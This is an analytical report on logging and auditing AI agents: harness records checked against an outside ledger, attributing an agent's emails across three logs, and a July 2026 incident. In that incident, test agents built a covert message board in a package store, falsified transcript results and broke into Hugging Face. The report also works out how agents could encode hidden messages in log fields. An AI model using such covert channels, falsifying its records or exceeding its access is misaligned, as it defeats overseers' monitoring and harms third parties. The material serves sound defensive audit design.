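- Level 1: an append-only record with one writer, with or without a hash chain
- Level 2: a second writer outside the harness, and a comparison of the two accounts
- Level 3: the same, with an outside anchor
- Level 4: a record that several parties keep

Fourteen frameworks were at level 0 and two at level 1. The audit didn't include Microsoft's toolkit or halo-record, but both would presumably reach level 1 when they save to a file. An outside witness wouldn't move halo-record to level 2, because the witness has no account of its own to compare with the vendor's.

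Dai and colleagues next tested whether a hash chain would reveal that the harness itself had falsified the record. They modified aider, an open-source coding assistant, and added a hash chain to its record. In 14 runs, the modified harness left out the model's reply. In another 14, it recorded the model as saying that every test had passed, though the model never said so. The chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness computed each hash from whatever it wrote.

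Records also lose content even when no one interferes with them. SWE-agent, a research harness for fixing software bugs, accepts one tool call at a time. If a model sends three calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and requests a single call, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the records omitted 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, and 19 runs had at least one call missing.

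A gap like this could mislead an investigator even though the harness never carried out the missing calls. Suppose the wholesaler's payments agent asks to pay suppliers A, B and C at once, and after a refusal asks to pay only supplier A. The log would show an ordinary payment to A but not the attempt to pay B and C.

The researchers examined 365 records that nobody had altered and found 33 that would mislead a reader. SWE-agent had written 31 of them.

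### How the experiment worked

The main experiment used five harnesses and fourteen coding tasks. Aider, cline and opencode are products for programmers, and SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent are research tools. Eight tasks recreate faults from real incidents with new code and invented data. The other six come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. Each harness attempted each task twice with each model it used, with a limit of seven minutes per run. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each ran in all five harnesses, for 140 runs per model, and GPT-5.5 ran in three, for 84 runs.

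Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then read records from these runs, though Gemini read only those from the Claude runs. Each model received the harness's record, the output of the failing test from before the run, and a list of the changes to the code at the end. The researchers' own software, not the harness, wrote the test output and the list of changes. Human volunteers repeated several of the measurements.

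The models had to describe the agent's steps, name the fault in the code and decide whether someone had altered the record. They also had to quote the passages they relied on. A program then worked out who had written each passage.

To answer the question about alterations, the researchers copied 115 records from the Claude runs and changed one item in each copy. An item is a piece of the agent's text, a tool call's arguments, or a tool's output. An omission removed an item, a rewrite changed one (for instance, from a failed test to a passed one), and a fabrication added something that never happened.

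To check whether the edits were easy to spot, the researchers showed a Claude model each original beside its copy and asked which was altered. They fixed their editing program until the model's accuracy fell from 84% to 58%, which is not reliably better than guessing. A DeepSeek model still picked the altered copy 61% of the time, so some traces of the editing probably remained.

### What readers noticed

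The records were useful for working out what had been wrong with the code. Claude named the fault in 91% of runs, Gemini in 74% and DeepSeek in 81%, whereas none of them got above 17% from the final code alone. Readers were much worse at noticing alterations:

| Reader | Altered copies it called altered | Clean originals it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
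| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations but also flagged two in five clean records as altered. Claude flagged 5% of clean records, and even that rate would be a nuisance in practice because most records in a normal company are clean. If 10 of 1,000 records were altered, Claude would flag about five of them and about 50 of the 990 clean ones. Auditors would have to investigate roughly 11 flagged records for every alteration they found, and would still miss half of the alterations.

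Larger changes were no easier to find. Claude's detection rate stayed between 44% and 53% from the smallest quarter of the changes to the largest.

Omissions by the harness itself were harder still. The researchers gave Claude and DeepSeek the records from the modified version of aider, along with honest records of the same tasks, and asked whether each was a faithful account:

| Record | Claude called it unfaithful | DeepSeek called it unfaithful |
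|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 of 13 | 11 of 14 |
| With the model's reply missing | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| With the false statement about tests | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

Neither model could tell a record with a missing reply from an honest one. Claude recognised the false statement every time, but only because the question made it suspicious. When the researchers asked Claude only to describe what happened, it quoted the statement as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

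The models also overestimated how well the records supported their answers. Gemini labelled 96% of its quotations as corroborated, meaning based on something other than the agent's own words, but the program that traced the passages classed only 41% that way. The gap was 18 percentage points for Claude and 46 for DeepSeek. Even the program's figure is generous, because tool output that the harness saved counts as corroboration. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material written outside the harness. An operator who has a model review logs should therefore be wary when the model claims that the evidence confirms an entry.

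### A second writer outside the harness

Dai and colleagues propose adding a second writer, a process outside the harness that keeps its own account of the run. They call this account the ledger. It covers two places where the harness has to interact with something else:

- Between the harness and the model, a proxy logs every request and every reply.
- Between the harness and the computer, the test environment logs every process that starts and every file that changes. In later runs it also logs each process's exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure.

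The log of processes and files partly answers Kuan's objection to proxies. It would show that an agent's code had written a file, though not necessarily which customer records the code had read from a database.

A program compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. If L is the set of items in the ledger and R is the set of items in the record, it looks for:

omitted items = L − R
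added items = R − L

The preprint calls the search for omitted items the query and the search for added items the reverse check. A comparison for the wholesaler's payments agent might look like this:

| Item | In the ledger | In the record | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model asks to pay £900 to supplier A | Yes | Yes | None |
| Model asks to pay £5,000 to supplier B | Yes | No | Omission |
| Model reports that a refund is complete | No | Yes | Fabrication |

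A rewrite leaves the original item only in the ledger and the changed item only in the record, so either check may find it.

The comparison matches text, so it needs no judgement from a reader. Each record format needs 15 to 26 lines of rules for splitting it into items, and some formats need exemptions for text that the harness itself legitimately writes. The exemptions depend on an item's place in the record, not its wording, because a dishonest harness could copy the wording of an exempt item to get a false entry past the check.

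Neither check establishes that a statement is true. If a malicious invoice misleads the model, the same false report appears in both accounts, so the program finds nothing wrong.

### Keeping the harness out of the ledger

The comparison is valid only if the harness cannot write arbitrary entries in the ledger. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers used database and network controls to restrict write access.

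The ledger is a database table in which every row names its writer. One process copies the harness's record into the table as the harness writes it, so that later edits to the original show up. Another process adds the outside record of model traffic and computer activity. Each process has its own database role, an account with limited permissions, which can insert rows only under its own name and cannot change or delete any row. The researchers tried to insert a row in the outside writer's name using the harness's role, and the database rejected it.

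This is a very narrow form of append permission. A dishonest harness with its own role's password could still add false rows about itself, but it couldn't make them look like the outside account.

The researchers also ran the harness in an isolated network whose only exit was the logging proxy. Without this restriction, a harness could contact the model directly and leave the conversation out of the ledger. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

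The original Claude runs had weaker protection. Both writers shared one role, and the harness inherited the database password from the program that started it, so the harness could have inserted rows in the outside writer's name. None of the five harnesses did. Other operators could easily make the same mistake, because programs often pass their settings, including passwords, to the programs they start.

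As the table's owner, the operator can still remove its protections or empty it. An auditor therefore has to trust the operator or find a copy of the ledger's contents elsewhere.

### How well the comparison worked

The researchers fixed all the rules and exemptions before the GPT-5.5 runs began. They then made 66 altered copies of the records and checked each one without using the original, as an auditor would have to. The two checks found 64 of the 66 alterations, and the reverse check flagged none of the 84 clean records. The query reported missing tool calls in 15 clean records, but SWE-agent really had dropped those calls.

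To test whether the reverse check raised no false alarms only because it was too lenient, the researchers compared 199 clean records with ledgers from runs of different tasks. The check flagged every record.

The results for the DeepSeek runs need more caution. The checks found 109 of 115 alterations in these records, which the researchers had not used to write the rules. But under the exemptions they had named beforehand, the reverse check also flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals. Most of these false alarms occurred because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger's model traffic has no copy of it. The researchers had exempted this output for one record format and later extended the exemption to two more. Under the full list of exemptions, the reverse check flagged only one clean record. Since they wrote part of that list after reading the records, this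 result probably understates how many false alarms an auditor would have seen at the time.

| Records | Fabrications found | Rewrites found | Omissions found | Clean records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek runs, five harnesses | 38 of 43 | 28 of 28 | 43 of 44 | 37 of 115, or 1 of 115 with every exemption |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 19 of 19 | 16 of 17 | 29 of 30 | 0 of 84 |
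| GPT-5.5 runs, cline and opencode | 21 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 21 | 0 of 56 |

The researchers added the last row later, under the same fixed rules. They had to correct its omission count because their scoring program couldn't properly read the exported copies of opencode's database and at first found only three of the eight omissions. The program found all eight once they decoded the export.

The checks found 98 alterations in the 115 altered copies that the people and models had judged. Comparing this result with theirs isn't fair, because here the checks could use the clean originals. The checks also caught all 28 false records from the modified version of aider, although those records had passed their own hash-chain check.

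The preprint includes a test in which a model that knew the rules tried to get false entries past them. The model found one gap, and a small repair closed it.

A harness could also give the same false result to the model and the record. In 14 runs, the researchers modified a harness to change failed test results to passes before the model received them. The false results went into the model traffic, so the ledger and the record agreed, and an operator who logged only that traffic would have missed the deception. The process log still contained the test program's real exit code, which exposed the deception in all 11 runs that had a failed result to change, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

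The model's provider can help when an operator is dishonest, because it keeps its own copies of calls. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and the checks gave the same findings when run on those copies. For cline and opencode, which the researchers added later, the provider returned copies of only 72% of cline's calls and 74% of opencode's. It also has no copy of the process log. A company that wants to rely on provider copies should find out which calls the provider stores and for how long.

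The second writer adds fairly little overhead. The proxy added about a millisecond per model call. Storing the outside account and one copy of each record takes 1.08 times the space of the records alone. The implementation in the experiment used 2.78 times the space because some harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step, and the copying process saved every rewrite.

The researchers registered their predictions before running the experiments. Of the 59 predictions for the later experiments, 45 held as written. The researchers list the ones that failed, which makes the favourable results easier to trust, but all the tests come from the team that designed the second writer.

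### Where the ledger stops

The ledger is weakest at the end of a run. If a harness changes the last tool output, the only outside evidence is an exit code, which shows whether a program reported success but not what it printed. The checks missed one rewrite in the first 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and it was a change to the last output. For a payments agent, the last output could easily be the bank's confirmation, which is probably the item an auditor most wants to verify. The wholesaler would need the bank's own record to verify it.

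The reverse check also ignores the prompts that a harness writes, because no outside writer can confirm them. A harness could put a false instruction in a prompt, such as one that appears to come from Priya, and the check would not report it.

All the tasks were short coding jobs under one operator, whom the researchers assume to be honest. An agent that works for days would produce a far longer record and might restart or change models. The coding tasks needed no internet access, so the researchers could block every outgoing connection except the one through the proxy. But the wholesaler's payments agent has to reach the bank, and its ordering agent has to reach suppliers' websites. Each of these connections would need its own logging, or the agents could act through them without leaving a full record in the ledger.

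The ledger also collects a lot of sensitive material. Halo-record keeps raw arguments out of its records, but the second writer needs the full text of every model request and reply to compare them with the harness's version. An operator would have to restrict who can read the ledger as carefully as who can write to it.

Each run also had its own record, so the experiment didn't test a log that several agents share. If the wholesaler's three agents shared credentials for the proxy, the ledger would distinguish them no better than a log that names a shared service account. The operator would have to give each agent its own credential for the proxy, and the proxy would have to write that agent's name in the row itself.

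## Attributing an agent's emails from three separate logs

A second log is most useful when an auditor knows beforehand which question they will use it to answer. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a book chapter from October 2026, works through one question about emails using three logs with different writers. The researchers made up all the records to teach the method and ran no agent, so the example shows how an auditor could reason but not how often such problems occur. They haven't tested the method, but they suggest testing it by planting known violations, deleting some of the records and counting the wrong verdicts.

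In the case, a firm has an agent that reads one folder of documents, summarises them and emails them to people. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Three parties write the evidence:

- The agent logs its own actions. The team that runs it supplies this log, which has signatures and a hash chain but no checkpoint with an outside party.
- The authorization server issues grants, which are permissions for particular actions, and logs each one. The firm's identity team exports this log.
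- The mail gateway logs each delivery and computes the hash of every attachment. All external email has to pass through it, and the IT department exports its log.

The firm owns all three logs. The second and third are independent only in the sense that the agent and its team can't write to them. That independence is enough for the firm's own investigators, but a customer who distrusts the whole firm would need a record from outside it.

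### Three verdicts

Nobody could check the firm's statement, because it doesn't specify a period, what counts as approval, or which records would settle the matter. The researchers call a claim auditable if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records.

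They rewrite the statement as a claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve a grant naming the recipient and the attachment's hash before the agent sends the email. A grant the agent obtained for itself doesn't count. One grant can list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve a batch.

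The rewritten claim leaves out emails without attachments, although an agent can disclose a secret just as easily in the body of an email. The firm's original statement could therefore be false even if the March claim were true.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts:

- Contradicted means that the records show at least one email that violated the policy. If the violation is a missing grant, the grant log must be complete for the relevant period.
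- Supported means that the evidence covers every relevant email and each one complied.
- Undecidable means that the evidence establishes neither. The auditor then has to name the missing record.

### Five states of the evidence

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step and lets the agent email any address, although the agent's task involves only one outside lawyer. The configuration shows what the agent could have done in March but not what it did, so the auditor can't determine whether the claim is true.

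State B adds the logs for an email called tx-19, which the agent sent on 4 March:

| Writer | Time | Entry for tx-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization server | 10:02:11 | A user called Alvarez approved grant g-5531 for this recipient and attachment hash |
| Agent | 10:02:14 | Sent the attachment to this recipient under grant g-5531 |
| Mail gateway | 10:02:15 | Delivered an attachment with the same hash to the same recipient |

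This email complied with P-7. The server's log shows that it was approved, and the gateway's log shows that it was delivered. These logs corroborate the agent's entry only because the agent couldn't write to either of them. If all three writers appended to a shared log with the same credential, the agent could have written all three entries itself.

In State C, the agent sent an attachment to press@example.net on 6 March in an email called tx-23. The agent's log shows that Alvarez confirmed the email in the agent's chat interface, but it records no grant. The gateway's log shows the delivery. The authorization server's log is complete for the period in which anyone could have issued a grant for this email, and it contains none. The email therefore had no grant, and this one email contradicts the claim for the whole of March.

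The agent's own software recorded the chat confirmation, so it doesn't change the verdict. P-7 requires a grant from the server, and Kasselman and colleagues likewise don't accept a local confirmation as authorization.

An auditor needs to know how long grants last before treating the absence of one as evidence. If Alvarez could have approved the email as early as January, the server's log must be complete from January onwards.

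In State D, the agent's entry for tx-31 names no grant and has no correlation identifier, a label that different logs share for the same request. The server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. A grant might have existed, so the verdict for this email is undecidable, and the researchers would report the lost log as a separate failure. This approach is fair to an honest operator, but it also lets an operator avoid a finding of violation by losing the records for the relevant hour. A customer could reasonably insist on a contract that holds the operator responsible for missing evidence.

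In State E, the signatures and hash chain in the agent's log are valid. The log contains three emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account, and the server has no matching grant for the fourth. The agent may have sent that email by a route it didn't log, its software may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

The auditor cannot determine whether the fourth email violated P-7 because the gateway recorded the account but not the program that sent the email. If the gateway had also recorded the sender's authenticated client identifier, the auditor could decide. An email from the agent would violate P-7, provided the grant log was complete, while an email from a person would fall outside the claim.

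### Matching entries across the logs

A correlation identifier makes the comparison straightforward. The software assigns one to each request, and every writer copies it into its own entry. As with the ledger in *Hearsay*, the auditor can then compare the logs in both directions, and can also look for each grant:

1. For each email in the agent's log, find the delivery in the gateway's log. This shows whether the recorded email was really sent.
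2. For each delivery from the agent in the gateway's log, find the entry in the agent's log. This shows whether the agent recorded all its emails.
3. For each delivery, find the grant in the server's log, and check the recipient, the attachment's hash and the time of approval.

Only the second check would find the extra email in State E.

Without an identifier, the auditor has to match entries by recipient, content and time, which is difficult when an agent repeats an action. Suppose the wholesaler's payments agent pays supplier A £900 twice in one afternoon, but Priya approved only one payment. The auditor could see that one payment lacked approval but might not be able to tell which.

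The identifier is only a label, so the auditor still has to compare the details. If the agent can choose the identifier, it could put tx-19 on a different email and make that email appear to have Alvarez's approval.

An identifier also can't replace a lost record. tx-31 would have led the auditor only to the missing hour in the server's log. A signed copy of the approval, kept elsewhere, would have been more useful. According to Munoz, the usual exchange of credentials and tokens leaves no lasting signed record of the authorization decision. Munoz's permit would provide one that includes a hash of the request's body. Both the permit and its closing record can carry a transaction identifier.

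The logs also need to contain the right details. The minimum audit fields in AIMS include a correlation identifier but not the arguments of an action, so an AIMS-compliant log could show that the agent had permission to send an email without showing the recipient. Nobody could check P-7 from that log. *Auditable Agents* proves more generally that if a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, compliance is undecidable, however many other events the log records.

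Matching the logs is even harder when several companies are involved. According to *AI Identity* (2026), if the firm's agent delegates a task to another company's agent, which passes it to a third company's, no standard ensures that the three companies' logs are consistent or even use compatible formats.

### Why a valid log can be incomplete

The fourth email illustrates a general problem, which *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* sets out as a proof. The proof assumes that:

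- the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its log but never records an action that it didn't take
- independent writers accurately record what passes through them, and the audited party can't alter or forge their records
- an approval that an independent writer records for a signed-in account came from the account's holder
- a complete log contains every event of its kind for the period

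Now consider two possible histories. In one, the agent sends emails a and b, both with valid grants. In the other, it also sends email c without a grant and leaves it out of its log. The agent's hash chain is the same in both:

h_1 = H(a, h_0)
h_2 = H(b, h_1)

The agent's signatures are also the same in both histories. If an outside party holds a checkpoint, that checkpoint contains h_2 and a count of two in either history. An auditor who has only this evidence must therefore reach the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" in the first, so to avoid both errors the auditor has to answer "undecidable".

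More frequent checkpoints wouldn't help, because the agent never submitted email c. The hash chain in *Hearsay* likewise verified on all 28 falsified runs.

The assumption that the audited party never invents actions is generous, but the proof doesn't depend on it. An agent that can also lie has more ways to produce a misleading log, which makes the claim harder to support. The assumption does matter for contradicting a claim, because in State C the gateway shows a delivery from a shared account, and the auditor relies on the agent's own entry to establish that the agent sent it.

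The gateway's log resolves the ambiguity between the two histories because it includes email c. If the gateway identifies the agent as the sender and the complete grant log has no grant for c, the two logs contradict the claim. Supporting the claim takes more evidence because the auditor must know that no email could bypass the gateway. An agent with a web browser might send an attachment from a webmail account, and the gateway would have no record of it.

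*HANSARD* proposes recorders at five points that an agent can't easily avoid: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages to other agents, writes to memory, and delegation. Each recorder numbers its own entries, so if someone later removes an entry, the numbering has a gap. This is stronger than letting the operator's software assign the numbers, as Emirdag's format allows. The scheme still doesn't cover channels that have no recorder.

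The mail gateway could also hold back each attachment, as Zhou's CATP holds back actions, until it had found a matching grant and saved its own entry. This would have stopped tx-23 instead of exposing it afterwards. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) calls such an arrangement completeness "by construction" and points out that merely telling an agent to log its actions doesn't achieve it.

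### A receipt from the other side

A customer who distrusts the whole firm might want evidence from whoever received the agent's request. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a system called Sello, in which the receiving service signs a receipt with its own key, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. The owner finds the receipt using a hash of the agent's authorization token.

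If the recipient's mail service issued such receipts, the firm couldn't forge one or quietly remove it from the public log. An outside auditor would still need the owner's help to read it, although Figuera suggests that a future version could also encrypt receipts for a regulator. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds in Figuera's tests, excluding the time to send it to a public log, so processing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

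Adoption is a much greater obstacle. No service was issuing these receipts when Figuera wrote the draft in May 2026, and Figuera acknowledges that services had no reason to. Receipts also can't reveal an action that involved no participating service, and a dishonest service could sign a false receipt.

Even valid receipts may not give the owner a complete record. If the public log contains 20 receipts for an agent and its operator returns only 10, all 10 will pass every check. The owner could download the entire log or have services submit receipts to several logs, but both options add work.

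### The key, the agent and the person

Attribution can mean establishing that a particular key signed an entry, that a particular agent acted, or that a particular person authorised the action.

Showing that a key signed an entry requires a valid signature and a trustworthy record of whose key it is. Showing that an agent acted requires evidence of the action itself and an identifier that no other agent or person can use. If several agents share the work, the log must also distinguish their roles. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, covers which agent planned an action, which one carried it out, who requested it, and under whose authority.

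Showing that a person authorised an action requires a record, made beforehand, that they approved its important details, such as the recipient and the attachment. An agent's use of the person's account isn't enough.

The emails differ in how much an auditor can establish:

| Email | Did the agent's key sign an entry? | Did the agent send it? | Did a person authorise it under P-7? |
|---|---|---|---|
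| tx-19 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| tx-23 | Yes | Yes | No |
| tx-31 | Yes | Yes, according to its own entry | Unknown |
| Fourth email | No entry | Unknown | No matching grant |

Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. They consider a call with valid credentials but no link to a person more dangerous than one without credentials, because it looks legitimate.

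The authorization server can also record an approval that the person didn't give. If an agent controls a browser in which Alvarez is signed in, it might approve its own request, and the server would record the approval as Alvarez's. Kasselman and colleagues recommend signing in with a phishing-resistant method, such as a passkey, and describe how the server can ask for approval on the user's phone. Both make it harder for an agent to approve its own requests, as long as it can't control the phone too.

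None of this evidence establishes intent. The logs for tx-19 show that Alvarez approved a file with a certain hash, but not whether Alvarez opened the file or understood what it would disclose. Asking for approval of each email separately might make this problem worse, because people who get constant requests may start approving them automatically. The researchers therefore defend P-7's batch approvals, which an auditor can still check.

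The agent's reasons are just as unclear. It might have sent tx-23 to the press because Alvarez asked it to, because it misunderstood a request, or because a document in the folder contained hidden instructions. All three explanations fit the entries in the three logs. To choose between them, an investigator would have to question Alvarez and read what the agent had been given.

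## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident and misuse by permitted writers

Investigators faced a much larger version of this problem in July 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had to find out who had attacked it, and OpenAI had to find out which of its agents had taken part and why. Both companies had many records, but none covered the whole attack. The agents had also kept a shared record of their own, in a place where nobody had expected them to write.

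### Notes in a package store

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other, but they all installed software from the same internal package store.

Agents had already begun using the store as a message board in May. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. To post them, the agents needed only the shared credential that OpenAI had given them for installing packages, so they were permitted writers using their access in a way OpenAI hadn't intended.

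OpenAI's staff noticed the board before the attack. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the store to pass messages, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs and restricted what agents could ask the store to do. On 8 July, agents started a new board in the store by writing messages in folder names. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that this took only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

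By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on this board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks they could not solve as intended. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

### Four days to identify the attacker

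In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but could not identify the model behind it. The company had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's internal systems led its staff to investigate the company's agents. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and its investigators had also found the same account and the address of OpenAI's package store. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and announced this on 21 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach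 of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear at the time whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

The credentials and addresses worked like correlation identifiers, though nobody had intended them for that purpose. Neither company could have made the match from its own records alone.

Hugging Face later published a fuller timeline, whose summary appears in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The timeline covers about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 clusters, between 9 and 13 July. It draws mainly on logs from an outside computer that the agents had used as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of these logs while stopping the intrusion, then matched them with its own platform's logs.

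The investigators' records had different gaps:

| Record | Size | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the message board | More than 70,000 messages and files | Messages sent elsewhere, and any that agents changed before OpenAI made the copy |
| Transcripts of OpenAI's agents | About 1,300 | Activity lost when the agents' environments reset, and false command results in about 7% |
| Hugging Face's reconstruction | About 17,600 actions | Agent logs that Hugging Face could not retrieve |

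The gaps affected the conclusions. Hugging Face's summary describes the attacker as one agent, whereas Wijk and colleagues counted about 700. Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked, a motive that would produce much the same list of actions.

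### What per-agent write permissions could have changed

None of the three organisations tested how different write permissions would have affected the incident, so the following comparison is this report's own analysis.

Attribution within OpenAI would have improved most clearly. If the package store had required each agent to authenticate with its own key and had added the agent's identifier to everything the agent wrote, investigators could have looked up the author of any message. Wijk and colleagues instead had to trace messages back through the agents' transcripts. The agents had also chosen their own names on the board, and the investigators at first took "PHASEONE" for a phase of a project. They learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it usually referred to an agent.

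A log service that recorded the sender and time of each entry would also have made reconstruction faster by supplying both facts directly. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate when each action happened. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions to check the method. Even with such a log, the investigators would still have had a lot to read. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, used about $400,000 of AI processing, and had to leave much of the reading to AI models.

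Permissions might also have prevented the May version of the board, because an agent that only installs packages doesn't need to write to the store. The July version would have been harder to prevent, because agents could leave messages with the permissions for installing packages. Removing an obvious right to upload files would not have been enough.

The four days between disclosure and attribution would probably not have been much shorter. The agents reached Hugging Face with other people's credentials, so Hugging Face's logs would not have contained the agents' OpenAI identifiers. Better records could have helped OpenAI search for its agents' contact with Hugging Face on 17 July, but only if someone had thought to search. The 27 June warning had correctly identified the message board, but the run continued.

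Restricting write access to a log also does not make it record actions taken outside the logged system. The agents used a third party's computer as a base and an outside account for storage, and some exchanged files through other services. OpenAI had no control over what those services recorded. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes a detailed log of everything that enters or leaves an agent's working memory, but it also lists unlogged side channels as an open problem.

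These permissions would also have failed to keep out false results. Some agents made their transcripts show one command while a different one ran, so the software permitted to write the transcript recorded a false result. Wijk and colleagues found only small tests of this technique, and found no agent that had successfully edited its transcript afterwards. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with Wijk and colleagues' findings, unless OpenAI's monitors use a different copy of the record from the one it gave the investigators.

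By 19 July, some agents had administrator rights over the package store, which let them change permissions. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, so Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that agents had edited it, although they thought this unlikely. An anchored hash of the board from 13 July would have let them check whether anyone had changed the messages sent up to that date.

### Any shared record can carry messages

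An audit log could serve the same purpose as the package store. An agent that can affect what a record contains can send a message to any agent that can observe the effect. For example, the wholesaler's ordering agent could write "payments agent: split large payments to avoid review" in the comment field of a stock order, and the entry would pass every check.

Even permission to read can allow an agent to write. OpenAI's agents also passed messages by requesting web pages with invented names, because the store saved those names where other agents could find them. Kodathala's gateway records refused calls and can repeat part of their arguments, so agents that could read its log might communicate through refused requests. Operators therefore have to check what a system saves when an agent requests something.

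The most thorough remedy is to give each agent a separate stream that other agents cannot read or write to. The log service can timestamp each entry on arrival so that an auditor can merge the streams later. As with Emirdag's separate chains, the auditor cannot be certain of the order of entries from different agents, but that seems acceptable where operators want agents to work independently.

Agents can share a stream more safely if they can append to it but not read it. The ordering agent's comment would then reach the auditor but not the payments agent. The log's replies to writers can still leak a little information. If the stock agent gets position 205 for one entry and 212 for its next, it can tell that other agents added six entries in between, and two agents could use such counts as a code. A shared quota also leaks information, because one agent can use it up and the other will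 notice when its write is refused. Giving each agent its own numbering and quota avoids both leaks.

Fixed fields reduce how much information an entry can carry. A field with n permitted values can carry at most log₂(n) bits per entry. Suppose a stock entry has one of 1,000 product codes and a quantity from 0 to 999. That gives a million combinations, or about 20 bits. At 200 entries an hour, the stock agent could send about 4,000 bits, or 500 characters of ordinary text. With a free-text field of 1,000 characters, it could send 200,000 characters in the same hour. The timing of entries can carry a little more information in both cases.

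To hide a coded message in fixed fields, a writer also has to enter false product codes or quantities, which a stocktake might expose. But the restriction has to cover every part of an entry that a writer can choose, including names and identifiers, because the July messages were in folder names rather than files.

Agents can get around a limit on the size of each entry by splitting a file across many entries. OpenAI's agents transferred about 6,000 files through the board this way, splitting each one into hundreds or thousands of entries. A size limit makes such transfers slower and more conspicuous, but the operator also needs to limit the total amount written.

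Most agents that work together need some way to communicate. The payments agent may need confirmation that the chairs arrived before it pays for them. It could check the warehouse system, or the operator could provide a monitored message service that authenticates senders. Neither requires access to the audit log. But agents that have an official channel may still improvise others. OpenAI trains its models to collaborate through a tool it provides, and it believes this training led some of them to look for other agents even when the tool was switched off.

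### Flooding and quotas

A permitted writer can also do damage by writing too much. Certificate Transparency's list of accepted roots keeps out spam from strangers, but it doesn't limit how much an accepted writer submits. OpenAI's package store failed on 4 July under sustained activity by agents. Hugging Face's investigators had to separate the attack's real effects from decoy activity. Flooding is the other problem that Shah and Kathrotia leave open.

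The usual defence is a quota for each authenticated identity, either in a capability token or in the log's own settings. One common form works like a tank of credits. Each entry uses one credit, the tank holds at most B credits, and the log service adds r credits an hour. Starting with a full tank, an agent can write at most this many entries in t hours:

N = B + rt

Suppose the payments agent can hold 300 credits, gets 200 more an hour, and uses one for each log entry. On an ordinary day the limit doesn't affect it. At the end of the month it has to make 500 payments within an hour, and each needs one entry for the permission and another for the outcome. Even if it starts with all 300 credits, it needs three and a half hours to get enough for all 1,000 entries. If the harness blocks unrecorded payments, some suppliers are paid up to two and a half hours late. Otherwise, the log is missing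 some of the payments from the busiest hour.

The operator could raise the limit at the end of each month, but a misled agent could then do more damage. Separate quotas for different kinds of entry seem better. Payment entries could have a high limit, since the bank will notice a flood of real payments, while routine queries and refused calls could have a low one. The log service could also combine repeated entries. If an agent makes the same forbidden call 4,000 times in ten minutes, one entry with the count and the times of the first and last attempts gives an auditor nearly everything that 4,000 entries would.

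When an agent reaches its limit, the log service should record this in an entry of its own, outside the agent's quota, and count the entries it refuses. Otherwise an auditor could mistake a gap caused by the quota for a quiet period. The service's entry also works as an alert, because a sudden increase in writing can be an early sign that an agent is malfunctioning or under an attacker's influence.

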